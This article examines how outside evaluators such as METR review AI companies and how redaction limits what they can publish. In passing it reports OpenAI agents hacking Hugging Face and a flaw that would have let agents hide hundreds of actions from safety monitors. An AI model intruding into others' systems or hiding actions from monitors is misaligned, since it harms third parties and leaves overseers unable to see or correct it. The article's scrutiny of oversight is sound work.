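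The agreement excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had investigated the attack, what it planned to fix and how the agents had come to behave this way in training. The researchers could therefore study the agents' actions but not assess those of the managers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI set the start at 26 June, but virtually all the records they read dated from 7 July or later.

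OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 agent transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers pointed out gaps in a draft, and on their last visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. It had selected these with a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. To check the new set, the researchers took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. Evaluators who can run such checks depend much less on the company's word.

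The researchers also could not question the unreleased model that made up about 95% of the agents involved, though OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. They asked to speak to staff investigating the attack and spoke to nine in some depth.

The test of OpenAI's monitoring system, which had begun a week earlier, gave evaluators more access but covered a narrower subject. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its safeguards in use. METR and Redwood had not verified this, whereas an employee could have checked a month later.

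Anthropic's October terms for METR came closest to giving outside evaluators the position of employees. Reuters reported that the six METR staff got office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic told its employees to share information with them, except in the excluded categories. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier for evaluators who can publish without approval but see less than METR does.

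The exclusion of model architecture is the most awkward of these limits, because some designs make a model's reasoning harder to read. METR can test how well monitors catch a model's misbehaviour, but any decline in their performance will be harder to explain or predict without seeing the design.

### Disputes over redaction

In September 2026 Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

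Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, only to remove confidential information. Both replies could be true even if the companies had asked for more control over reports a few days earlier.

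The companies' worry about secrets is reasonable. METR uses codenames for unreleased models even between people who know which model they mean, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026). It still had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive, according to its *Updates*. An evaluator who has worked inside two rival companies could also accidentally reveal a secret.

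Even a company that can't veto a conclusion can change how readers judge it by removing the evidence. Suppose evaluators find ten important facts, six reassuring and four alarming. If the company removes the four as trade secrets, the public reads six reassuring facts and an alarming conclusion with no apparent support. Readers are better off if the evaluators can at least tell them that the missing evidence was important and whether it was reassuring or alarming.

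METR has had this right in some projects but not in others. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and judged whether Anthropic's reasons for each kind of redaction were good. For the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues stated on the front page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI removed some context about how the main model had been trained and used, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private report.

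METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, flagged a redaction only when METR considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that this judgment was subjective and that the companies removed a number of interesting details that the report didn't flag. METR sent the companies the draft to notify them, not to ask for their approval.

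In its November study of Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities at about twice the earlier rate and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to passages thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

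This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's October promise of narrow redactions, although the study had been under way for months and may have had its own terms. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR see data on its training methods and unreleased models that companies normally guard closely, and for letting it publish an alarming conclusion. Readers still have to take much of that conclusion on trust. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own policy. Her opinion has no formal effect, since Anthropic decides whether it has crossed its own thresholds.

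### Evaluators compared with employees

Outside evaluators are little more independent than employees in how they are appointed, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose them too. Companies taking part in METR's four-company assessment could also withdraw at any time and for any reason. Once it has access, though, METR is probably safer than an employee. A company can dismiss an employee it dislikes over a breach of policy and say that the details are confidential, but it would have to explain to reporters why it ended METR's access.

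METR has a much clearer advantage on pay. It takes no payment from developers for its assessments, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR. Its evaluators would not lose millions in unvested shares by writing a harsh report. METR does accept free use of the companies' models, as its *Featured Research* acknowledges, and it used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation. It could have paid for that use from those commitments, but it could not have bought access to the agents' private reasoning or a desk inside OpenAI.

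Evaluators generally know less than the employees they work beside. A safety researcher who has spent two years at a company knows which tests people distrust and who objected to the last launch. An evaluator depends on staff to tell her these things. METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

METR interviewed about 15 key staff for its November study, but the agreed scope left out especially sensitive topics. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research restricts unapproved conversations with staff. One measure against leaks that Reuters describes would have a company's employees watch the evaluators work. That might well prevent a theft, but managers would also learn which staff had talked to the evaluators. OpenAI has dismissed people who had worked closely with outside researchers, so its staff have more reason than most to want such conversations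 kept private.

The evaluators' greatest advantage is that they can publish. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk from automated AI research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the small sample and the framing of questions in a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on. If an Anthropic employee had made the same criticism internally, the chief executive could have ignored it. Five months after the review, Anthropic gave METR more access than before, so an adverse report does not necessarily end the relationship.

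In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. They were aware that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted this one. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stand by their conclusions.

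Few companies' employees would admit this much in public, and the admission makes the rest of the report easier to trust. But the pressure it describes is the same one that in-house staff face, except that evaluators risk losing future access rather than salary and shares. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The pressure may feel more respectable to evaluators than to employees, because evaluators can tell themselves, quite possibly correctly, that a gentler report now will let them investigate something worse later.

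More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. If there were enough evaluators, a regulator could assign them to AI developers at random and pay them from a central fund, as in the experiment with Gujarat's factories.

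There are currently too few outside evaluators. Barnes has said that METR is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make the shortage worse. The shortage gives METR some bargaining power, because a company that stopped inviting it would have trouble finding another evaluator whose approval meant as much.
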